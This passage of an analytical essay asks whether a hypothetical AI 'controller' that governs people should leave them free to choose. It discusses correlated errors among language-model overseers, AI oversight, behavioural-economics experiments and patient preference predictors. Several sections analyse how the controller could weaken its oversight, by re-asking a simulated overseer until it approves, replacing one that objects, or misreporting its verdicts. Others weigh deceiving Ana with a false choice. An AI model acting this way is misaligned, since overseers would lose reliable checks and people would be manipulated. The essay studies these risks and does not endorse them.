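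In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the same inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

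But voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that voted failed 131 times. A dependent check can therefore be worth having, although anyone who assumes it is independent will greatly overestimate how many failures it catches.

These results raise problems for both sides of the argument. A simulated overseer is much less separate from the controller than the students were from each other, so its errors should overlap more with the controller's. But the students' errors overlapped even though they had separate lives and educations, so having a human do the checking does not guarantee independence either.

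### Language models that check one another

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether AI models make the same mistakes. It compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, 71 models on about 14,000, and 20 models that rated how well job applicants fitted job descriptions. When both models in a pair got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the set of 71 models and 42% of the time in the set of 349. If models had picked among the wrong answers at random, these rates would have been 33% in the set of 71 and 13% in the set of 349.

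Such overlap distorts the scores when one model grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It also understated the accuracy of better models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. An overseer that shares the controller's mistakes could therefore approve bad decisions and object when the controller corrects one.

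Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this bias more precisely. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement to be expected by chance. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

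On yes-or-no questions, chance agreement between two such models is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 91% of questions, κ is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is and which wrong answer it is most likely to give.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against the Qwen model's 41%.

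Their study also supports the idea that a weaker but different overseer can be useful. In a separate experiment, they trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. The strong models improved more on tasks where the weak model's mistakes differed from their own. This relationship was much weaker, but still present, after accounting for the gap in accuracy. The experiment concerned teaching a model rather than catching its errors, so it is only indirect evidence about oversight.

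### Adding more reviewers

A controller might hope to solve the problem with a large panel of simulated reviewers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel contains about as much information as

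*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. However many judges one added at that correlation, the total would never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72% of the time, no better than its best member, though independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would very rarely have all agreed on a wrong answer. Unanimous approval from a simulated panel is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

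Averaging a model's repeated answers removes only some of its error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating unfamiliar quantities. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, the random differences among its answers were unrelated, so averaging could remove them. But averaging did not remove the model's average error on that question. These average errors were correlated between models at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme cases.

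A majority vote can reject the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A controller that investigated every objection instead of counting votes would have had a chance to discover the majority's errors, but it would also have investigated many wrong objections.

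Mixing different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among programs from different models achieved 43 to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. A simulated overseer that runs on the controller's own model is closer to the single-model case.

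It is hard to tell in advance which models will differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But in Kohli's tests, a Claude model and a Gemini model were the most similar pair. Models' names don't reliably show which ones are similar either. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that had no publicly stated connection but gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

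### Whether better models share more errors

Both of the 2025 studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for shared developers and designs. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group. The models' mistakes still became more similar as accuracy rose.

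A controller and its overseer can therefore each become much more accurate without catching many more errors between them. If each misses 10% of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss 3.7%. If each then halves its miss rate to 5%, but the correlation rises to 0.6, both miss 3.1%, which is only about a sixth less.

Nobody knows whether the trend will continue. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, assumes it in an economic model where rising capability removes individual errors faster than shared ones. The trend could reverse if developers began deliberately training models to differ. The developers of the models in the 2025 studies mostly had other goals.

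### What independence requires

Suppose a retired employment inspector named Ruth reviews the system's decisions about jobs, and the system proposes to replace her with an emulation of her. Even a perfect emulation could be a much worse check than Ruth, because her independence depends partly on her position relative to the system.

An overseer needs information that doesn't come through the system. Ruth can telephone a former employee, visit the office or talk to Ana without the system listening. Her emulation knows what she knew when she was scanned, but all it learns about a new case is what the system chooses to tell it. The system could give the emulation its own channel to the outside world, but this would help only if the system let it use the channel freely.

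She also needs a *separate history*, so that her habits of thought do not come from the same source as the controller's. Of these conditions, an accurate emulation meets this one best. Ruth spent thirty years dealing with dishonest employers, and a good scan would preserve what that taught her. A digital twin would do worse, because the underlying language model would fill every gap in Ruth's record with its own assumptions. Even an emulation would gradually become less separate if all its later experience came from the system.

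An overseer needs *separate interests*, because she may keep quiet if she has something to lose by objecting. The emulation might care about Ana as much as Ruth does, but the controller decides whether to keep running it and could replace it with one that objected less if it objected too often. Ruth would be in a similar position if the system paid her pension and could stop the payments.

Finally, she needs *the power to act on a disagreement*. Ruth might be able to suspend a decision until somebody investigates it, or tell a newspaper. The emulation can only give a verdict, and the controller may ignore it or ask again with the case presented slightly differently. If the emulation has a 30% chance of approving a bad decision on each attempt, ten attempts give about a 97% chance of at least one approval. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because the controller might believe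 that each new version explained the case better.

### Whether designed reviewers could do better than people

The emulation's disadvantages come from how the controller uses it, and a controller that wanted a good check could use it differently. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* suggests that the controller might also design minds more varied than human ones and use those instead. It could do this without knowing its own mistakes, by training reviewers on different data and with different methods, and letting them run their own experiments. The partial success of mixing today's models makes this more plausible.

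The difficulty is choosing which reviewers to keep, since some of the new minds will be odd in useful ways and others will be bad at the job. If the controller judges them by how often they agree with it on cases it considers settled, it will discard any reviewer that correctly rejects one of its false beliefs. It needs another source of right answers. It can check a belief about a bridge's strength by testing the bridge, but much of the evidence about whether Ana is content in her new city has to come from Ana. The case for designed reviewers is therefore stronger for engineering mistakes than for mistakes about people's lives.

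*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* also says that people working with an AI play worse chess than the AI alone, and that doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's often diagnose less accurately than the AI alone. The page cites no studies, but its objection shows that the calculation of joint misses is incomplete because it ignores false alarms.

If 10,000 decisions still contain ten errors after the controller's own review, an independent person who misses 30% of errors would find seven. If she also objects to 2% of the sound decisions, she would raise about 200 false alarms. A controller that had to obey every objection would reverse 200 good decisions in order to correct seven bad ones. But if each objection only led to an investigation, the controller would carry out about 30 investigations for each error found. That would be worthwhile for decisions about surgery but not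 for decisions about lunch. The investigations would also have to do more than ask the controller again.

### How independent people are

Human overseers may share an AI's errors because the AI learned from human writing. In the formula above, if a human misses 30% of errors and her misses have a correlation of about 0.25 with the controller's, she does no better than the simulated overseer with a correlation of 0.6. Measuring human overseers' independence is therefore important, but few measurements exist.

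Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth four to six independent judges, about twice as many as the AI panel. But the estimate treated people as interchangeable and took most people's answer as correct. The comparison therefore favours people, because an error that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three AI models' forecasts with the outcomes of 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites earlier estimates of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation between the models reflects luck, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

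Spiro also compared the errors of human forecasters with those of the models by subject. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the two patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. He takes this as a sign that the models inherited human biases. But the comparison covered only five subjects, and the similarity disappeared in later questions. His data are too limited to show how much human and model errors overlap, though they give some reason to doubt that the two are wholly independent.

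People may also come to rely on the system they are supposed to check. If Ruth accepts the system's view without looking in half of all cases, and checks independently in the other half, the share of errors that both miss is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 3% = 6.5%.

She is then about as useful as the simulated overseer with a correlation of 0.6. Spiro looked for signs of such reliance in 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The human forecasts moved towards the AI's, but their movement towards the truth could explain all of this shift. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so the result is weak evidence that ordinary users don't rely on AI in this way.

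A controller that relies on human overseers has a reason to leave them considerable freedom. If it chose Ruth's news, colleagues and training, her errors would gradually come to resemble its own. People who have lived without its guidance are more useful to it as a check, and also as a comparison group when it wants to measure its influence.

However, this may be a reason to let only a few people choose. If human errors have a correlation of 0.2, fifty people are equivalent to about 4.6 independent judges, and no number of people is equivalent to more than five. A controller that wanted only a general review of its policies could ask a few dozen people and manage everybody else. To catch mistakes about a particular person's life, it would need that person. Ruth can notice that an employer is dishonest, but Ana is more likely to notice that the system has misunderstood her.

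### The controller's reason and the reason of those it governs

The controller wants an independent check because it may be wrong by its own standards. The more often it makes mistakes that its simulated overseer would share, the more it should want this check. It can't easily tell how often that happens, because its estimate would come from the same beliefs as the mistakes.

More testing may not settle whether a simulated overseer is an independent check. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that where failures must be extremely rare, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. If one decision in 10,000 contains an error that the controller's own review misses, collecting a dozen such errors would take about 120,000 decisions, and someone other than the controller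 would have to identify them.

As prediction improves, the error-correction reason for letting people choose therefore weakens more slowly than the informational reason. A controller can be very confident about what Ana wants and still have no good estimate of the mistakes it shares with its overseer. But if little is at stake, asking a person may not be worth the trouble, even when the controller is very uncertain about shared mistakes.

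A further problem is that Ana sees none of this. If the system reports that a simulated inspector approved its decision, she can't tell whether the inspector saw all the facts, whether it had refused nine times before, or whether the simulation ran at all. Even if the system ran the simulation honestly, its report is the only evidence she has.

Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the decision is bad. An honest overseer would approve every good decision and a tenth of the bad ones, so an approval that she could trust would lower the chance to

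(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system would report an approval whatever the overseer concluded. It would then report approval for a bad decision 55% of the time, so a reported approval lowers the chance that the decision is bad only to about 5.8%. If a dishonest system also makes more bad decisions, the report should reassure her even less. A more accurate simulation would hardly help, because most of her remaining doubt is about whether the system reports the verdict truthfully.

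Ana also has reason to want a check on the controller's aims, though a controller indifferent to her would not want one. An outside evaluator would serve her much better, and so would an emulation of Ruth that Ana's lawyer ran on his own computer, with access to the facts.

A controller that cares about Ana has some reason to give her a check she can trust, even if it is sure of its own honesty. For an indifferent controller, her inability to verify its claims matters only if it leads her to resist or work less well.

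## Whether people must be left free in order to do their best work

Suppose the system can predict with certainty that Ana would accept a job, so asking her would give it no new information. It may still have reason to ask, because she might put more effort into a job she chose than into one she was assigned.

We can add it to the earlier figures. Say that a job Ana would welcome is worth 10 if she accepts it herself but only 7 if the system accepts it for her, because she then makes less effort to settle in. If she never errs, the gain from asking her is

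10*p* − [7*p* − 20(1 − *p*)] = 3*p* + 20(1 − *p*).

This comes to 4.7 when *p* is 0.9, 3.17 when it is 0.99, and 3 when it is 1. The informational part, 20(1 − *p*), shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 1, leaving only the motivational part. If asking subtracts 0.5, the system should still ask, however well it predicts her. But the 3 is an invented figure, and real people may not lose that much effort when someone else decides. A capable controller may also be able to get the effort in another way.

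### A model of authority and effort

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a boss might give up the right to decide. In its model, a boss (the principal) and a subordinate (the agent) look for a project. All the projects look alike until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that nobody would pick one blindly. The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project would yield, and the agent has probability *e*, which rises with the agent's effort. The two may prefer different projects, although each gets something from the other's favourite.

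*Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority picks her favourite option whenever she is informed. If she is uninformed, she approves whatever the agent proposes, so he has real authority. If she delegates formal authority to the agent, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed, and she cannot overrule him. If he is uninformed, he follows her suggestion.

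For example, suppose the system employs Ana to find a site for a music festival. The system gets 1 from its own favourite site and 0.9 from hers. Ana gets 0.8 from her own favourite and 0.4 from the system's, and her effort *e* lowers her payoff by *e*²/2. *E* is fixed to keep the example simple.

If the system keeps the decision, Ana's search matters only when the system is uninformed. She expects

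0.4*E* + 0.8(1 − *E*)*e* − *e*²/2,

which is highest when *e* = 0.8(1 − *E*). The system expects *E* + 0.9(1 − *E*)*e*.

If the system delegates, Ana expects

0.8*e* + 0.4*E*(1 − *e*) − *e*²/2,

which is highest when *e* = 0.8 − 0.4*E*. The system then expects 0.9*e* + *E*(1 − *e*).

Let *E* be 0.3. If the system keeps the decision, Ana's effort is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the system gets 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.56, or about 0.65. If it delegates, her effort rises to 0.8 − 0.12 = 0.68, and the system gets 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.32, or about 0.71. The system does better by delegating, even though Ana doesn't always pick the site it would have picked.

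Now let *E* be 0.95. If the system keeps the decision, Ana's effort falls to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, but the system hardly needs her and gets 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.04, or about 0.95. If it delegates, her effort is 0.8 − 0.38 = 0.42, and the system gets 0.9 × 0.42 + 0.95 × 0.58, or about 0.93. It should now keep the decision.

| *E* | Ana's effort if the system decides | System's payoff | Ana's effort if she decides | System's payoff |
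|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 0.875 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

The gain from delegating is 0.28*E* − 0.32*E*². It is zero when the system knows nothing, because it then never overrules Ana. The gain rises to about 0.06 when *E* is 0.44 and falls back to zero at 0.875. The motivational reason therefore strengthens at first as the system learns more about the sites, and weakens only later. Aghion and Tirole likewise conclude that a very well-informed principal should keep authority, because the agent's initiative then matters little.

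A system that cannot promise to leave the decision alone may end up worse off by learning more. If it keeps the decision, its payoff falls from 0.72 when *E* is zero to 0.65 when *E* is 0.3, and stays below 0.72 until *E* reaches about 0.61. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the extra information changes how hard somebody else works.

*E* measures how much the system knows about festival sites, not how well it predicts Ana. The principal in this model already foresees exactly how hard the agent will work under either arrangement, and delegates for that reason. The system can therefore lose its reason to delegate by learning more about the sites, but not by forecasting Ana's effort better.

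The model covers work in which people have to find out what should be done. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases where everybody knows in advance what the wrong action is, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling. In those cases, closer checking makes people behave better. If a controller wants Ana to follow a fixed procedure, this model gives it no reason to let her decide.

### Delegating to get people's agreement

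People may also refuse to take part unless they keep control of certain decisions. Aghion and Tirole give as examples clothing, hairstyle and life outside work, which have little effect on how hard employees try but matter to them a great deal. An employer who leaves these decisions to employees can offer lower pay or ask for control over something else in return.

Setting effort aside, they derive a rule for which decisions to delegate. It compares what the agent loses when the principal's favourite option replaces his own with what the principal loses in the opposite case. In the festival example, Ana loses 0.4 and the system only 0.1, so the decision is a good one to leave to her. The rule doesn't depend on how well informed either side is, because authority matters only when both are informed and want different things. A change in how likely both are to be informed therefore changes the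 gain and the loss from delegating in the same proportion.

This reason can therefore still apply when the system has perfect information. When *E* is 1, delegating lowers the system's payoff from 1 to 0.96 but raises Ana's, after subtracting her effort, from 0.40 to 0.48. If she would accept 0.06 less pay in return, both would be better off. But the system has to bargain only if Ana can refuse to work for it. A controller that can compel her doesn't need her agreement, unless it cares about her or about having her consent.

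### How people respond to control

The best-known experiment on the subject is in Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Each agent had 120 units of money and could transfer any number of them to a principal, who received twice what the agent gave up. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum transfer, which was 5, 10 or 20 units in separate groups of 134 to 144 people.

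A selfish agent would transfer only what the rules required, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose the minimum. But when the minimum was 5 or 10, most agents transferred less if the principal imposed it than if they were left free, and principals who imposed it earned less on average. Most principals apparently foresaw this and left the agents free. When the minimum was 20, the loss in goodwill roughly cancelled the extra amount that selfish agents had to transfer. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. The negative effect disappeared in another version of the experiment, where the experimenters imposed the minimum instead of the principal.

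Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) found a weaker effect in *Hidden Costs of Control*, which repeated the two lower minimums three times with 364 students in Germany and Italy. Some agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but the reduction was mostly small and rarely outweighed what the principal gained from the minimum. FORRT's database of replications lists a later version of this work in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control* and classes the outcome as mixed.

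Ploner and colleagues also asked their participants how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces with and without control. Their answers showed a strong dislike of control, much as in the original study, although they had reacted only mildly when their own money was at stake. In a further experiment, 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose, and control again did more harm than good. A controller that built digital twins from questionnaires could therefore overestimate how much effort it would lose by giving orders.

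*Self-determination theory*, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, offers a broader explanation of such reactions. It holds that people need autonomy (the experience of their actions as their own), competence and connection to others, and that pressure that frustrates the need for autonomy weakens their interest in the activity. Ploner and colleagues trace this research to Deci's work in 1971 and cite considerable laboratory evidence for it. The workplace evidence they cite is more mixed. In a field study by Nagin and others, an employer reduced its monitoring, and a significant fraction of employees took advantage of the change, while others did not.

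Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control*, tested the effect on 693 workers in an online job market who did not know they were in a study. Each worker received a dollar for transcribing information from 20 pictures of a lacrosse match, with no checks on the work. They then did 20 more for a second dollar, but some learned they would lose it if they marked more than eight pictures as unreadable. Workers could easily get round this rule by typing in false information, so it did little to prevent shirking. The researchers designed it that way to isolate any negative reaction to control.

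The rule reduced correct transcriptions by 5.5% on average. It reduced them by 8.7% among workers who had spent more time on the first set of pictures, and had no such effect on the others. Correct transcriptions fell by 20.5% for the hardest third of the pictures but did not fall significantly for the easiest third. The loss was therefore greatest among the most willing workers and on the hardest tasks, where an employer usually has the most to lose. But the job lasted only a few minutes, and an effective rule might have improved discipline enough to outweigh the lost goodwill.

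People may also react differently when a machine controls them. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reports an online experiment with 244 pairs of principals and agents. The agents moved sliders on a screen to the middle of a line, and each correct slider earned money for both members of the pair. Under control, an agent who placed too few sliders earned nothing. The principal decided whether to impose this rule in some pairs, and an algorithm decided in others.

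Control by a human principal increased performance, even with a demanding minimum, but made agents less likely to trust the principal with money afterwards. Control by the algorithm did not change performance, and people seemed to resent it less. Together with the vanishing effect in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, this suggests that people react largely to what they think control implies about them. If so, an impersonal controller might lose less of their effort. But this algorithm chose at random, and participants knew only that an algorithm was deciding. A system that restricted Ana because it predicted she would be lazy might offend her as much as a human manager would.

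These experiments mostly measure how people react to minimum requirements. They do not show that people work harder for years in a job they chose themselves. They make the 3 in Ana's case plausible for some people and some kinds of work, but the number could be much smaller for others. Strict control sometimes increases effort.

### How much people will give up to keep a decision

People also value making decisions for more than the results they get. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment designed to separate this additional value from the value of the results. Each principal could either choose a task and how much effort to put into it, or delegate both choices to an agent with different preferences. A principal who delegated could require a minimum effort.

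Delegating becomes more profitable as the requirement rises. Once it offers higher expected earnings than keeping control, a principal who still refuses to delegate is giving up money to keep the decision. Bartling and colleagues found that principals did this, and that the large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond their practical benefit.

The result suggests that a controller would have to offer people a lot before they willingly gave up their decisions. It is only indirect evidence about Ana, because these principals were keeping control of a task they shared with an agent, and she wants control of her own life. It also does not show whether people are right to value deciding for its own sake, but a controller that needs their agreement has to take into account that they do.

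### If the controller can predict which incentives will work

A controller that needs Ana's effort might be able to get it without leaving her free. Aghion and Tirole rule this out in their basic model by assuming that extra pay does not motivate the agent. Suppose that pay does motivate Ana, and that the system keeps the decision about the festival site but pays her a bonus *s* each time she finds out about the sites, even if it then overrules her. Her effort becomes 0.8(1 − *E*) + *s*. When *E* is 0.3, a bonus of 0.12 raises her effort from 0.56 to 0.68, the same as if the decision were hers.

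The bonus costs the system 0.12 × 0.68, or about 0.08 on average. That leaves the system with about 0.65, no better than if it had kept the decision and paid no bonus. Even the best possible bonus leaves it with only about 0.654, compared with 0.708 from delegating.

But suppose the system learns that Ana works just as hard for a word of praise, which it loses nothing by giving. It then gets 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.68, or about 0.73. This is better than delegating because the system gets the same effort and can still overrule her. Predicting people well could help a controller find such incentives.

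In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues combined the results of many economic studies and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. They found that financial incentives have a weak effect on average, even in laboratory experiments. Some people may still respond strongly, but today's digital twins would not identify them reliably, though better methods might.

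A controller could also use prediction to decide whom to control. In the transcription experiment, the rule had no negative effect on the less motivated workers. An employer that could identify such workers might impose strict rules on them and leave the others free. Such prediction therefore removes the argument that a controller should leave everyone free because it can't tell who will react badly. The controller still has reason to leave a particular person free if freedom motivates her.

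### If people only feel that they are choosing

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent's effort depends on what she expects. If Ana believes the festival decision is hers, she works as hard as if it were. The system could let her believe this and still get its own way, perhaps by claiming that her favourite site was already booked. When *E* is 0.3, the system again gets about 0.73, compared with 0.71 from really delegating.

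Deceiving Ana gains the system about 0.02 per decision over honest delegation until she finds out. If she then stops believing the system, her effort falls to 0.56 and the system gets only 0.65 per decision from then on. Deception is therefore worse than honest delegation if she finds out before about 73% of the decisions are over. The risk of discovery gives a controller some reason to be honest, but less if it can predict what would make her suspicious.

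Self-determination theory gives a controller little reason to leave people free, because it concerns whether people experience an action as their own. A girl who wrongly believes that she picked the violin may practise as much as one who did. The experiments on control don't settle whether people must actually be free either, since the agents in them knew when somebody was controlling them.

But a false choice is a poor substitute for a real one if the controller wants Ana to learn how to decide. Suppose she chooses a bad site and the controller secretly switches it for a better one. The festival goes well, and she concludes that she chose well. To learn from her decisions, she has to see their real results, including the bad ones.

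A false choice also can't provide real consent. If the controller wants Ana's informed agreement, because it respects her or because a law requires it, it has to let her refuse. If it only wants her not to resist, it is enough for her to believe she agreed.

Ana can also lose much of her influence without any deception. When *E* is 0.95 and the system really delegates, she finds a site herself only 42% of the time. In another 55% of cases, she finds nothing and follows the system's suggestion. She keeps formal authority over every decision, but the system has real authority over most of them. She chooses to search less because she can rely on its advice, as people do in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse.

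### If machines can do the work

A controller no longer has to motivate people if it can do without their labour. Suppose that the system could replace Ana with a machine that searched for festival sites and shared the system's preferences. With *E* at 0.3 and a machine that succeeded as often as Ana does when she has the decision, the system would get

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.68 ≈ 0.78.

The system gets 0.71 by delegating to her, so it would replace her if the machine cost less than about 0.07 to run. A machine that cost nothing to run would be the better option for the system even if it succeeded only 59% of the time, compared with her 68%. People can therefore lose this protection even when they are better at the work than the machine.

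If a controller wants only the finished work and can use machines to do it, it no longer has reason to leave people free so that they work well. This matters most if the controller is indifferent to people, because it then has little other use for their effort. It might still avoid provoking people who could sabotage its machines, but that reason weakens as it gets better at preventing sabotage.

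A controller that cares about Ana may want things for her that only she can do. A machine can play the violin, but Ana has to practise if she is to learn it. After an operation on her knee, she has to do the exercises herself. A machine also can't consent to a treatment or a marriage on her behalf.

### When better prediction favours freedom

Suppose Ana will do her knee exercises six days a week if she chooses the programme and three if the controller assigns it. The controller has predicted her response to every form of praise, payment and pressure it could use, and none would get her to exercise more than four days a week. It has also predicted that she would see through a false choice. More accurate predictions would only make it surer that it should let her choose. As long as a controller needs effort, learning or consent that people give only when they really decide, its predictions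 give it a reason to leave them free.

This may require little freedom. If Ana does the exercises equally well whether she picks from three programmes or thirty, the system has no motivational reason to offer her more than three. It also has no such reason to let her decide where she lives, unless that affects her exercises. And if her neighbour works just as hard at a programme the system assigns him, the system has no motivational reason to let him choose at all.

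## What is lost when a correct prediction replaces a choice

Suppose the system assigns Ana's neighbour the same exercise programme he would have picked. The controller has lost no information or effort, and the neighbour's knee heals as well as if he had chosen the programme himself. He might still object that nobody asked him. Hospitals face a related question, because doctors often have to treat patients who cannot say what they want.

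### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

When an adult loses the ability to make medical decisions, a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, makes them instead. In many countries the surrogate should use *substituted judgement*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if they had been able to. The claim is that the right decision is the one the patient would have made. Better prediction can help answer the question, but it cannot show that the moral claim is true.

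Surrogates often predict patients' wishes incorrectly. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and others found that they were right about 68% of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes the 16 studies behind this figure, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients read hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke, and said which treatments they would want. Their surrogates independently predicted their answers.

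*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates chosen by patients predicted their wishes no better than surrogates assigned by law, and that earlier conversations about treatment did not significantly improve accuracy. The evidence on conversations is mixed, however. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, found that surrogates had a median accuracy of 71%. It includes a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes predicted them much better than those who had not.

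Even a high accuracy rate may reflect little knowledge of the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But only five patients would have refused the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them. Guessing "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time.

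### Algorithms that predict what patients want

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the predictor would start with a large survey of people's backgrounds, values and preferences in hypothetical medical situations. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with the respondents and estimate what the patient would want.

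*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing this group forecast with a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. In its example, a 26-year-old woman is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Most women like her might refuse it, but her own writing might suggest that she would accept it. The model would also estimate how certain she would be and how much say she would want her family to have.

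In the first tests, models have predicted patients' preferences about as accurately as relatives do. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, one from information likely to be in medical records, and one from richer personal information. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. Like the 96% in the stroke study, this figure means little until it is compared with the accuracy of predicting the same answer for everyone.

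In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 artificial patients, whose choices they generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices between two treatments, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. It was more accurate when the treatments differed more obviously. The test shows that a model can find patterns in a person's choices, but not how well it would predict the choices of a frightened patient facing a real treatment.

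A more personal system scored higher, but with a much smaller group. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an AI to represent them in decisions about future care, and reported 86.7% agreement between the people and their AI. If two of the 15 changed their minds, such a figure could move by 13 points.

*Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no hospital was using a predictor 18 years after the original proposal. Predictors are also hard to test on the patients who need them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that a patient who dies can never confirm the prediction, and one who recovers may have changed. Researchers therefore have to rely mostly on asking hypothetical questions of people who can still answer.

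Earp and colleagues want surrogates and doctors to use the predictor alongside their own knowledge. This could help even if the predictor were no better than a relative. If each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree 58% of the time and be right in about 84% of those cases. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the doctors know that they need other evidence. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the predictor has learned mainly from what the relative said about the patient.

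### Whether a prediction respects the patient

Some critics think that even an accurate predictor would fail to respect patients, because it might reach the right answer for reasons that aren't their own. Suppose Ana is unconscious after an accident and would refuse a ventilator because she dreads depending on machines. A predictor might predict her refusal from her age and the region where she grew up. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents the objection that medical decisions should rest on the patient's own values, not on correlations across a population.

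Defenders of the predictor reply that it uses Ana's birthplace as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason to refuse a ventilator. Similarly, a friend can tell from Ana's voice that she is tired without thinking her voice is a reason for her to sleep.

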